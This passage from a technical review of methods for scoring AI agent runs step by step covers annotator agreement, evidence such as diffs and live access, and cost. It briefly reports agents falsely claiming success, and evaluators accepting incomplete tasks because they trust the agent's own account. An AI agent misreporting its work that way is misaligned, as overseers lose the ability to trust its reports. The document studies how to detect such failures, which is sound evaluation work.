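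| Subgoal targeted | Annotator and reviewer, working separately | Kappa 0.987 |
| Subgoal completed | The same | Kappa 0.940 |
| Subgoal progressed | The same | Kappa 0.869 |
| Subgoal feasible | The same | Kappa 0.847 |
| Whether an evaluator's flag and critique were right | Three annotators, 15 runs | Alpha 0.78 |

(Krippendorff's alpha, in the last row, measures agreement beyond chance, like kappa, but works with more than two people.)

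Fan and colleagues gave their experts the official solutions, along with labels from three language models, because people had labelled complex tasks less consistently in pilot studies. They told the experts to verify every step themselves. Both experts may still have drifted toward the same suggestions (anchoring), which would raise their agreement without making the labels more accurate.

To check whether the models' suggestions had biased the labels, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without them. The new labels matched the final ones on 84.06% of steps. They conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and probably didn't introduce much systematic bias. They also note that the final labels agreed with each of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the experts were not just copying any one model.

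This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some anchoring. The 89.1% is agreement between two individuals, while the 84.06% is agreement between new annotators and labels that the experts had settled by discussion. Agreement with the settled labels was five points lower, even though discussion might be expected to make labels more accurate and therefore easier to match. If chance agreement was the same in both cases, 84.06% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. It would be better to compare two people who both worked without suggestions. Until someone does that, a difference of a few points between two evaluators on these labels is hard to interpret once both score in the high 80s.

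*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, relied on models even more. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then independently reviewed the failed runs. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label, but some of it may come from starting with the same draft.

Wang and colleagues did not let their annotators use language models, and still got higher kappas than Fan and colleagues for all four fields. But they had made the task easier. They dropped every task whose goal was not perfectly clear, corrected the lists of subgoals beforehand, and allowed each step to target only the current subgoal or the next one. The last rule probably explains much of the 0.987.

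The alpha of 0.78 is for an easier task, because Pisupati and colleagues' annotators only reviewed errors that an evaluator had already flagged. This took about 20 minutes per customer-support run and 30 minutes per coding run, compared with the 5 to 20 hours per desktop task. Reviewing only flagged errors saves time, but the labels can then be used to measure only how many flags were right, not how many errors the evaluators missed.

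Wan and colleagues don't report how often people agree on individual steps, so an evaluator's agreement with their step labels can't be compared with agreement between people. The labels may still be good. One annotator checked each label twice, and an independent expert who later judged whole runs matched 80.9% of the final verdicts.

Some studies report agreement between models instead. Two models that labelled the same runs with Huang and colleagues' software agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Models can share a misunderstanding, so agreement is better evidence that the instructions are clear than that the labels are right. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compared three models and found that they agreed less as the categories became finer. Reducing nine classes to two may therefore make labels more consistent, although it hides the difference between a serious mistake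 and a harmless repetition.

### Why neutral and feasible are the hardest labels

Fan and colleagues found that evaluators have more trouble with neutral steps than with correct or wrong ones, and they attribute this mainly to the label itself. Whether a search was useful often depends on whether the agent later uses what it found, but the labeller is supposed to ignore what happens later. In the refund run, the agent read the policy and then disregarded it. Reading it was a sensible way to reduce uncertainty at the time, so the step deserves a +1. A labeller who looks ahead might give it a 0, which would lower the run's score from 60% to 40%.

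The boundaries between the neutral label and the other two are also unclear. Fan and colleagues label acceptable exploration 0, redundant attempts that waste effort −1, and exhaustive searches that the task requires +1. An agent that opens ten files in search of an invoice could be doing any of the three. Neutral steps make up only 3% to 10% of steps, depending on the task set and whether the run succeeded, so annotators and evaluators see few examples.

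Feasibility is hard to label because it concerns what the agent could have done. A labeller can show that a subgoal is feasible by finding one way to complete it, but showing that it is infeasible means ruling out every way, including options in sub-menus that nobody has opened. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why annotators agree less about feasibility than about the other fields. These disagreements also affect other labels, because a "no" for feasibility forces a "no" for progress and completion. Agents spent an average of 18.8 steps on subgoals that they attempted but that annotators considered infeasible, so one disagreement can change dozens of labels.

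Judging progress has a similar problem. If an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug in the same step, Wang and colleagues think an evaluator could reasonably answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether the step made progress.

The shop can avoid some of these difficulties by asking narrower questions. People should rarely disagree about whether the agent ran the eligibility check before issuing the refund, even though they may disagree about whether reading the policy was useful. It would make sense to record the answer separately, not as part of a general score for the step. A narrow question also makes it clearer what an evaluator needs to see to answer it.

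## Giving the evaluator the environment's state

The tool calls and the shop's policy show that the support agent skipped the eligibility check, and the database shows whether the customer got the $80. Evaluators differ a lot in how much of each kind of evidence they get.

The table lists six ways of supplying it, roughly from weakest to strongest. A shop can combine several of them.

| Form | Record | What the evaluator sees | What stays invisible |
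|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and tool outputs | The same, or a shortened version | Anything no tool reported |
| Inferred state | The transcript | A second model's account of the database after each tool call | The same, plus that model's mistakes |
| Screens | A screenshot or interface tree before and after each action | Some or all of them, with the actions | Data that isn't on the screen |
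| State diff | Snapshots of a database or file system | What differs between two snapshots | Omissions, and anything outside the snapshots |
| Live access | An environment in the state the agent left it | Whatever the evaluator looks up | Whatever it doesn't look up, and earlier states unless someone saved them |
| Fixed rules | Logged calls, data and permissions | Nothing, because code does the scoring | Anything no rule covers |

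### Transcripts and inferred states

The shop's system wrote the tool output "Refund issued", so it is better evidence about the database than the agent's reply in step 5. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use phone apps and images, the evaluator relies on tool results and the database, but not on the agent's own claims.

A transcript still leaves out whatever the tools don't report. If the refund tool returns "Refund issued" and the payment then fails in the background, the transcript looks the same as it would for a real refund. Evaluators can also miss evidence that is in the transcript, as Advani's often did when agents falsely claimed success.

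A second model can track the state for the evaluator. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, built such a system at PayPal for agents that handle shopping and accounts. After each tool call, a language model infers from the run so far what the database should now contain. A lookup leaves this inferred state unchanged, and an action such as adding $200 to a balance changes it only if the tool's output reports success. The model works from the full record each time instead of updating its last answer, so a mistake at one step need not carry over to the next. At the end, another model compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the expected result.

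The advantage of inferring the environment's state is that nobody has to build a backend. Chuang and colleagues point out that AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. Three people checked 50 inferred states from the middle of conversations and, by majority vote, judged 92% correct. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If each state had a 92% chance of being correct, independently of the others, every state would be correct in only about two-thirds of runs with five tool calls.

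Chuang and colleagues also report that their final evaluators agree with people more than 90% of the time. That is true for spotting information invented by the simulated user or tools, where two experts and the model all agreed on 94.7% of conversations. But they all agreed on 82.7% when judging whether the agent completed the goal, which is the verdict that matters most. Three-way agreement is a strict measure, since a single dissent counts as disagreement.

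An inferred state contains no evidence that wasn't already in the transcript. The PayPal system has no real database for the inferred state to conflict with, and its tools are also language models, which answer from that state. In a real shop, the same method would record an $80 refund whenever the refund tool reported success, whether or not the money moved. The method therefore seems poorly suited to checking real outcomes, though it seems a good way to build test tasks quickly.

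### Screenshots and interface trees

Systems usually record the work of agents that click and type by taking a screenshot before and after each action. Some also save the interface tree, a structured list of the buttons, text fields and other elements on the screen. Wan and colleagues' evaluator uses written summaries of how the screen changed after each action, which are shorter than the images.

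*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of evidence matters. The researchers collected 931 runs by four phone agents on 289 tasks. Two to four people labelled each run a success or a failure, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The researchers tried six evaluator methods, each with five language models. Five methods came from earlier work (SPA-Bench, AndroidArena, AgentRewardBench and two from A3), and the sixth was a simple new one.

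| Method | What the evaluator sees | Accuracy across five models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | Every action and up to 48 screenshots from the whole run | 84.9–90.9% | 87.7% |
| AgentRewardBench | The last screenshot, its interface elements and a summary of each step | 82.8–89.3% | 86.1% |
| SPA-Bench | Every screenshot, with marks where the agent tapped or scrolled | 80.1–90.6% | 85.5% |
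| AndroidArena | Actions and interface elements as text, usually without images | 79.0–88.2% | 84.7% |
| A3, subgoals | A model-written list of subgoals, checked against a few screenshots at a time | 78.1–83.7% | 81.0% |
| A3, final state | The last screenshot and its interface tree | 76.4–83.8% | 79.6% |

The method that gives the evaluator only the final screen does worst on average. The AgentRewardBench method also provides just one screenshot but does much better, which suggests that the evaluator needs some record of the earlier steps and that text can be enough. However, the methods also use different prompts, so the table can't show whether the evidence explains the difference in performance.

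Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore varied the evidence within their simple method. With three screenshots, adding interface trees raised or lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Adding the agent's own reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points but didn't help Qwen2.5-VL. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was right on 91.2% of runs with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and on 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

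With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five older methods misjudged each of 48 runs. In 12 of these, the evaluators relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. In 8, the final screen looked right but the result was wrong. In another 7, the agent had succeeded but no screenshot showed the change, so more or sharper images can't fix these errors.

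However, reading the state directly may not have helped much overall. AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks, has programs that inspect the device. These programs matched the human labels on 94.6% of 205 runs, compared with 92.2% for the simple method with GPT-5-mini, a difference of about five runs. The human annotators worked from screenshots too, so they may also have missed changes that the evaluator couldn't see.

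All these figures are for verdicts on whole runs. An evaluator that labels single steps is less able to compensate for a missing image, because the evidence for one click may be in just two screenshots.

### State diffs

A diff lists what changed between two snapshots. For a database, it lists the created, updated and deleted rows, with their old and new values. For a file system, it lists the changed files and lines. A diff is short even when the database is large, and it can reveal changes that the agent never mentioned, such as a refund that also cancelled the customer's subscription.

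MM-ToolSandBox takes one snapshot before the run and one after. Each of its 258 tasks comes with a list of expected changes, which a program matches as closely as possible to the actual changes. Identifiers and numbers must match exactly, while free text gets credit for overlapping words. The program then calculates precision (the share of actual changes that were expected), recall (the share of expected changes that happened) and their F1. If the agent changed any table that the task shouldn't touch, the score is zero.

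If an agent asked to create two appointments creates both correctly but enters one twice, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/2, and its F1 is 0.80. That score fairly reflects how close the final state is to the target, but it would be generous for an assistant that leaves duplicates in someone's calendar.

The benchmark also has an LLM evaluator, which passes a run only if it meets five criteria, including correct information and no side effects. The evaluator failed 52% of GPT-5.4's runs with an F1 of at least 0.8, and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. GPT-5.4 got slightly closer to the expected states on average (0.865 against 0.848), but the evaluator passed only 41.5% of its runs, compared with 48.8% for Opus. Ma, Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower pass rate to more factual errors and side effects in runs that came close to the target.

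Some of these failing verdicts are probably wrong. In a check of 100 runs, the evaluator failed 12 of the 44 that most experts had passed, but passed only 2 of the 56 that most experts had failed. The paper is inconsistent about whether the evaluator sees the diffs, so we can't judge from the verdicts how useful diffs are to a language model. The snapshots are taken only at the start and end, so the diffs can't show which step caused a change.

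### From two snapshots to a step label

Scoring individual steps requires snapshots of the environment's state before and after each action. The following procedure combines parts of the systems above and is a reasonable starting point, although nobody has shown that every part is necessary.

1. Choose which tables, files and settings to save, including some that the task shouldn't affect. Leave out fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last page view.
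2. Take a snapshot before the action, using an account that can read data but not change it.
3. Let the agent act, and log the call, its arguments and the response.
4. Take a second snapshot once the environment has settled.
5. Have a program compare the two and list every change with its old and new values. If there are none, write "no change", so that the evaluator doesn't mistake an empty field for missing data.
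6. Add the user's request, the requirement that applies to this action, and a complete list of earlier calls. Number each item.
7. Ask the evaluator for a label and the numbers of the items that support it. Allow it to answer "not enough evidence".
8. Have a program confirm that the cited items exist.

The last check catches evidence that the evaluator made up, but it doesn't show whether an item supports the label. Citations also help people review flags faster. For the sixth item on the list, someone has to decide which requirement applies. If the policy is short, including all of it is probably safer than letting a model select the relevant part.

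For step 4 of the refund run, the evaluator would get something like this:

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Request | Refund the order in full |
| 2. Policy | Run an eligibility check before any refund |
| 3. All earlier calls | Verify customer; look up order; read policy |
| 4. This call | Refund $80; response: "Refund issued" |
| 5. Diff | Status: "paid" to "refunded"; amount refunded: 0 to 80; no other changes |

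Items 1, 4 and 5 make the step look correct. The agent refunded the right amount on the right order and changed nothing else. The evaluator can see the problem only by comparing items 2 and 3, because the policy requires a check and the earlier calls don't include one. A good answer would label the step wrong and cite those two items.

The diff can't reveal this, because it shows only the effects of calls, and the fault here is a check the agent didn't make. The evaluator also needs to know that item 3 lists every earlier call. Otherwise, the agent could have made the missing check and someone could have cut it from the log to save space.

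For the other four steps, the diff is "no change". Agents spend much of their time looking things up, and the diff is the same whether a lookup was useful or pointless. The evaluator can still check the agent's reply in step 5 by comparing "your refund is on its way" with the latest snapshot.

### Delays, other people and hidden facts

The procedure assumes that an action takes effect at once, that nobody else changes the data, and that the snapshots include everything relevant. Real shops often violate all three assumptions.

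A refund might go into a queue and reach the payment provider overnight. A snapshot taken a second after the agent's action would show no change, or a status of "pending", and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the action had failed. Delaying the snapshot helps with short delays. For longer ones, the shop can record the refund's transaction number, label the step provisionally, and check again the next day. The transaction number also lets the shop attribute a late change to step 4 instead of whatever the agent was doing when the change appeared.

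A diff can include changes the agent didn't make, because it shows every difference between two snapshots, whoever caused it. If a colleague corrects the customer's address while the agent is issuing the refund, the diff will include the new address. This can happen in benchmarks as well as in busy production systems, since the simulated customers in τ²-Bench's telecom tasks also make changes. The best remedy is an audit log that records who made each change. In testing, it is simpler to give each run its own copy of the environment, although that doesn't separate the agent's changes from those of a simulated customer.

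Some of the state will stay hidden whatever the shop does, such as the payment provider's records, which belong to another company. When evidence is hidden, the evaluator would do better to answer "not enough evidence" than to treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

Giving the evaluator facts the agent hadn't seen can also distort the labels. Suppose the agent does run the eligibility check, the tool wrongly returns "eligible", and the agent issues the refund. The evaluator can see in the database that the customer isn't eligible. The refund was harmful, but the agent did nothing wrong under Fan and colleagues' rule of judging each step by what was known at the time. The evaluator therefore needs to know which facts the agent had seen, and it can tell if tool responses and diffs are kept as separate items, as in the table above.

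### Letting the evaluator look for itself

Snapshots contain only what someone chose to save. An evaluator with tools can choose what to look up, for instance by opening a file or querying a database. *AJ-Bench* tests how much this helps, using 155 tasks and 516 runs across web search, data systems (files and databases) and office software.

For data systems and office software, it rebuilds the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, which the evaluator then explores. In one example, an agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The evaluator looked up the picture's position after the first step, after the drag and after the last step, and clicked on the picture in the live program. It found that the picture's distance from the left edge had increased from 364 to 930 pixels.

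Replay works only if the same actions lead to the same state again. The benchmark leaves out office tasks with unpredictable pop-ups and keeps those whose final state was reproducible. Anything that depends on the date, a random order number or another person's reply could make a replay diverge, so it makes sense to compare each replayed response with the logged one and stop at the first mismatch. After the original run, a replay could also supply the snapshots for step scores, one taken after each action. For the refund, the replay would have to use a test copy of the shop, since the real system might pay the customer twice. Even in a copy, an evaluator that can click could change the state it is supposed to inspect.

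The main experiment compares the same model with and without access, on the same runs. The scores are F1 for recognising successful runs (or, in web search, correct items within an answer), multiplied by 100 and averaged over three attempts.

| Task type | Runs | GPT-5-mini, without → with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, broad | 27 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
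| Search, deep | 156 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Presentations | 42 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Average of the seven | 516 | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Every score in the table improves, by about 13 points on average for each model. That average gives 24 text-document runs as much weight as 156 deep-search runs. Weighted by the number of runs, the gain is about 10 points for GPT-5-mini and 14 for DeepSeek. Both models gain least on databases, where GPT-5-mini's 1.8-point gain is well within the variation between attempts.

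Access improved 11 of the 12 scores for four other models, each tested on three of the seven task types. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7. A stronger model can make up for some of the missing access. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. The way the evaluator operates its tools also matters. In another agent framework, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on broad search with access, below its 60.8 without access.

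An F1 around 70 is not far above what an evaluator would score by passing every run. The published error rates imply that 45% of the file runs and 47% of the database runs succeeded, so passing every run would score about 62 on files and 64 on databases. It would score about 67 on office tasks, where half the runs succeeded. Several of the scores without access to the environment's state are below these baselines.

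With access to the environment's state, GPT-5-mini got better at recognising successful presentation runs but not at catching failed ones. It wrongly failed 67% of the successful runs without access and 29% with it, while the share of failed runs it passed barely changed, from 14% to 16%. Even with access, evaluators passed many failed runs in data systems. GPT-5-mini passed 38% of failed file runs and 35% of failed database runs, and DeepSeek passed 49% and 57%. For a shop that wants an evaluator to catch bad refunds, how often it passes failed runs matters more than the average gain.

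Most of the remaining errors weren't due to a lack of evidence. For DeepSeek without extended reasoning, between 78% and 100% of the errors in each task type happened after it had called suitable tools. It then misread the output or drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one run, the agent had to fix a bug in a machine-learning program and changed the wrong line. The evaluator read the entire file but never checked the line with the bug. In another, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The agent left one copy of each behind. The evaluator found the duplicates, considered the strict reading of the instruction, and then accepted the agent's looser one as defensible. (The instruction was arguably ambiguous, so the stored label may be partly to blame.)

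Extended reasoning didn't solve this. It left DeepSeek's average almost unchanged, and GPT-5-mini did better with medium effort (76.0) than with high effort (73.8). Allowing more rounds of interaction helped, especially when the limit had been very low.

AJ-Bench supports step scoring only indirectly, because its verdicts cover whole runs or, in search, items within an answer, never single actions. Access to the state also gives the evaluator more rounds and more computation, so the gain may not be due to the state alone. Most of the questions are about results, which a final state can often answer, rather than whether an action was allowed or useful at the time. A direct test would have the same evaluator label the same steps with and without the diff, and compare both sets of labels with people's. Mohammadi's tests with planted faults vary what the evaluator sees, but they also vary its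 instructions.

### Fixed rules over the log

If the evidence is already in a structured log, code can sometimes score an agent without a language model. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a system for agents that answer questions from company records. The system drafts a contract from an observed run, specifying where an agent must look, what it may use, and which time and access limits apply. After a person corrects the draft, code compares any run's logged tool calls and final answer with the contract.

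There are three kinds of question, and each run gets separate scores for its answer and for how the agent reached it:

- Did something fail to happen, such as the writing of an incident report? A "no" isn't enough, because the agent has to have searched the places where the report would be. The search counts for 70% of the score.
- Could a certain employee have known something on a certain date? The agent may use only records that existed by then and that the employee could open. This counts for 60%.
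- Would a later event have changed if an earlier one had gone differently? The two events need a link such as a shared ticket number, because happening close together isn't enough. The evidence and the answer count equally.

In one of Flynt's cases, two language models gave an agent's plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1. The log showed that the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on, and the rules gave the answer 0. Flynt chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the two approaches disagree.

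This method suits the unchecked refund well. The rule could be that every refund call must follow an eligibility check that returned "eligible" for the same order. Code would flag step 4 every time, and it would also catch an agent that checked the wrong order. It would need only the call log, not the database. *TRCA* also applies fixed rules to transitions, though its purpose is to train agents.

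Flynt emphasises that the same log and contract always produce the same score. This makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent, but the score is only as good as the contract. If the system drafts the contract from a run in which the agent skipped the eligibility check, the contract may lack a rule requiring that check until a person notices. A rule can also be too strict, for example when a colleague has confirmed eligibility by phone but the log doesn't record it.

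The shop still needs a language model for questions that no rule covers, such as whether a lookup was sensible, but it can add the rule's result to the evidence for each step. The evaluator would then read "no eligibility check before this refund" as a sixth item, and wouldn't have to find the omission by comparing the policy with the list of calls.

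## Running the evaluator over a long trajectory

The evidence for all five steps of the refund run fits on a page, and a language model can read it in one call. Desktop runs are much longer. The runs that Wang and colleagues had people label average 55 steps and go up to 149, with a screenshot for every step. One agent they tested later, Minimax M3, averaged 201 steps per task. A label may depend on a single number in one screenshot, so the evaluator has to find the right screenshot and then read it correctly. Wan and colleagues argue that these are separate jobs.

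### What extra screenshots do to a verdict

The simplest approach is to give the evaluator every screenshot. Wan and colleagues tested whether the extra screenshots make the important one harder to read. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot settles whether the agent completed the task. They always included that screenshot and added either others from the same run or noise images that took up the same number of tokens. The evaluator was CUAJudge with a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it gave one verdict per run.

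Adding screenshots from the run lowered the evaluator's F1 from 68 to 61. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, which means the evaluator passed more failed runs. When noise images were added instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, and the content of the extra screenshots seems to have distracted the evaluator.

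Larger models may cope better. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as evaluators of whole runs, normally giving them the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by two or three points, with no clear trend. However, extra screenshots could supply missing evidence as well as distract the model, and these effects may have cancelled out.

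### Three ways to divide the work

| | One call per step | Whole run in one call | Condense, then look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a call reads | One step, with some record of earlier ones | Every step and screenshot | One or two screenshots, or a text timeline |
| Calls for 55 steps | 55 | 1 | 110 to write the timeline, then up to 8 rounds of questions |
| Uses later events | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can label a step before the run ends | Yes | No | No, but it can prepare the timeline |

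Wang and colleagues started with more than one call per step, asking a separate yes-or-no question about every combination of step and subgoal. An average run needed about 500 of these questions, plus any follow-up questions about feasibility, progress and completion. The calls could all run at the same time, but this method didn't account for the order of the subgoals.

The next version made one call per step and gave the evaluator the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. The evaluator could choose only the current subgoal or the next one. This needed far fewer calls, but they had to run one after another because each depended on the previous answers. It also seems fragile, because if the evaluator moves on to the fourth subgoal too early, later calls can't go back to the third.

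Wang and colleagues dropped this version after noticing that the evaluator was mostly reusing information from earlier calls. They don't report that version's scores, so it may have been at least as accurate.

A shop that wants to stop a bad refund before it goes through has to use this design, because the later steps don't exist yet. To score step 4, the evaluator would need only the policy, the three earlier calls and the proposed refund. The design also keeps hindsight out of the labels, so it doesn't suit labels that depend on later steps, such as Wan and colleagues' "wrong action".

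In Wang and colleagues' final design, the evaluator assesses the whole run in one call. It receives the list of subgoals and, for every step, the agent's reasoning, its action and a screenshot. It returns a list with one entry per step. The input averages about 144,600 tokens per task, or roughly 2,600 per step.

A single request could contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 MB. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about the size of the request, the number of images or the context window (the amount of input a model can take at once). Those errors are not evidence of how well these models would have labelled the steps.

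An evaluator that sees the whole trajectory at once can compare any two steps, which helps when the fault is an omission. But it also sees how the run ended, and it may not ignore that even when told to. Wan and colleagues' test suggests that the many screenshots could also be a problem, although nobody seems to have repeated the test with a model as strong as GPT-5.6.

### Condensing first and looking up evidence later

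SeekJudge, the evaluator that Wan and colleagues built, never reads more than two screenshots in one call. It divides the work among four roles:

1. **Condense** reads the screenshots before and after an action and describes the change in a few lines of text.
2. **Ground** reads the screenshot before the action and the raw command, such as a click at coordinates 128, 453. It names the button or other element at that position.
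3. **Seek** reads the timeline made up of these two entries for every step. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and writes a specific question about it.
4. **Analyze** receives only that question and that screenshot, and returns the answer as text.

Seek adds the answer to the information it already has and can then send more questions, for at most eight rounds. Each round can include several questions. When Seek has enough evidence or reaches the limit, it assigns each step to one of the nine classes described earlier. It also scores the whole run from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, including how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is.

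The same model is used for all four roles. Wan and colleagues trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on the outputs of larger models, using about 10,900 tasks, but the pipeline also works with models without this training.

Suppose the support agent had issued the refund by clicking through the shop's desktop software. Ground might output "clicked Issue refund", and Condense might output "status changed from Paid to Refunded". Seek could then query the amount shown in the confirmation window, and Analyze would return "$80" from that one image. The agent skipped the eligibility check, so there is no screenshot of it to query, and Seek would have to detect the omission from the policy and the timeline.

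For a run with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with about 80,000 for CUAJudge. If each kept growing at its current rate, CUAJudge would fill a 128,000-token context window at about 90 images and SeekJudge at about 700.

SeekJudge processes about three images per step before Seek makes any queries (two in Condense and one in Ground), so it doesn't read fewer images overall. This is practical because the model is small. Condense and Ground can also run while the agent is still working, which in training cut the extra time per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

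Wan and colleagues also tested larger untrained models with parts of the pipeline removed. Removing the questions lowered F1 by 7.0 points for error steps but by only 2.3 points for whole runs, so looking up details apparently matters more when the evaluator has to label individual steps. With the questions gone, also removing Condense lowered step-level F1 by another 4.4 points, while removing Ground instead of Condense raised it by 1.4. That rise may be chance, but these results give little evidence that Ground helps.

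The main risk is that Condense leaves out a detail, such as a small warning in the corner of the screen, so Seek doesn't query that screenshot. Wan and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

### Splitting a run into subtasks

*GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the screenshots but divides the run into subtasks. A model first reads a text summary of the actions and marks where each subtask starts and ends. A separate call then examines each subtask with its screenshots, rates it a success, partial success or failure, and lists any problem steps. A final call uses these reports to judge the whole run.

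The test used 932 runs from an e-commerce platform, each labelled by people as a success or failure. WebJudge, the strongest of the other evaluators tested, picks out key screenshots and reads them together. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on whole runs.

| Steps in the run | Under 10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 97.6 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
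| WebJudge | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 75.0 |

GUIDE's accuracy stays between 93% and 98%, while WebJudge's falls by 17.9 points from the shortest runs to the longest. GUIDE's lead first narrows from 4.7 to 2.4 points and then widens, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as growing steadily with length. Only 18.2% of the longest runs succeeded, so an evaluator that marked every one as a failure would have been right 81.8% of the time, more often than WebJudge. Judging by the published percentages, this group probably contains 44 runs, in which case GUIDE's lead there amounts to eight runs.

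Splitting the run seems to help. A single call over the whole run was right 85.6% of the time. Splitting it and asking only for a verdict on each subtask raised this to 93.2%, and the detailed reports raised it to 95.8%. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the final call with a rule that failed any run with an unsuccessful subtask, accuracy dropped to 87.4%, mainly because agents often recover from mistakes.

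GUIDE doesn't compare the problem steps it lists with human labels, so these results don't show how well it would score steps. The subtask boundaries could also hide the fault in the refund run. If the policy is in one subtask and the refund is in another, an evaluator call given only the refund's screenshots and a list of subtasks may not detect the missing check. Every evaluator call would therefore need the policy and the list of earlier calls from the evidence table for step 4.

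### Platforms and the agent's own account

OSReward's 1,019 runs come from the web, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and three people labelled each run as a success or a failure. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of the runs correctly. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, it was right on 69.7%, the same as an evaluator that labels every run a failure. Across the evaluators, Windows runs in this subset were the hardest to judge and phone runs the easiest.

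Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared the evaluators with the programs built into three older benchmarks. The best evaluators agreed with the programs on nearly 90% of phone runs, came within about 6 points of that on the web, and did much worse on desktops. Length may be part of the reason, since phone runs often take about a dozen steps and desktop runs can take a hundred. But the platforms also differ in their software and tasks, and some of the disagreements probably come from errors in the programs. These verdicts also cover whole runs, not individual steps.

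Text affected the evaluators' verdicts more than screenshots did. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success. Sun and colleagues think this happens because evaluators rely on the agent's own account.

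This is an argument for keeping the actions but clearly separating what the agent claimed from what the environment reported. SeekJudge's timeline partly separates them, because Condense describes the screenshots instead of repeating the agent's explanation. Wang and colleagues' single call includes the agent's reasoning next to every screenshot.

### Model size, reasoning effort and cost

Wang and colleagues ran their single-call evaluator with three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive) at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores below are macro-F1 against human labels, and the mean covers all four label fields.

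| Model and effort | Mean score | Feasibility score | Output tokens per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, maximum | 82.0 | 61.9 | 12,004 | $249.60 |
| Sol, medium | 80.1 | 64.1 | 3,631 | $198.52 |
| Sol, none | 74.8 | 67.5 | 2,069 | $188.99 |
| Terra, maximum | 80.9 | 62.0 | 18,266 | $155.04 |
| Terra, medium | 76.2 | 67.4 | 2,925 | $98.89 |
| Terra, none | 77.2 | 65.2 | 1,961 | $95.36 |
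| Luna, maximum | 75.7 | 58.9 | 18,111 | $15.45 |
| Luna, medium | 71.3 | 57.3 | 2,942 | $9.90 |
| Luna, none | 71.0 | 58.9 | 1,932 | $9.53 |

The totals are estimates for one full evaluation at list prices, without discounts for repeated input. They are consistent with one pass over all 305 tasks, or about 82 cents per task for Sol at maximum effort and 5 cents for Luna. They don't include the cost of running the agents or collecting the human labels. Running Luna as the agent cost about 51 cents per task, so labeling those runs with Sol could cost more than producing them.

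At maximum effort, Terra scores 5.2 points higher than Luna but costs ten times as much, and Sol scores only 1.1 points higher than Terra and costs 60% more. Wang and colleagues ran each setting once, and repeated runs in their early tests differed by up to 0.6 points, so the difference between Terra and Sol is fairly uncertain.

More reasoning on a cheaper model can be better value than less reasoning on an expensive one. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. Turning down Sol's effort saves relatively little because reading the input accounts for about $176 of the $249.60. Sending fewer or smaller screenshots is probably a better way to cut costs, if a team's own tests show that the labels don't get worse.

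Reasoning didn't help with every label. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort raised Sol's score for completion from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its score for feasibility from 67.5 to 61.9. Terra's feasibility score also ended lower, although it peaked at medium effort, and Luna's showed no clear trend. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning seems to have made Sol more likely to overestimate what the agent could still achieve.

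Judging whole runs can be cheaper. Sun and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $100 to judge all 1,019 runs, or 10 cents each, with five screenshots per run. OS-Shepherd-9B, a small model they trained for the purpose, would cost $1.36, but it was right on 60.2% of the difficult runs, compared with 69.7% for Opus.

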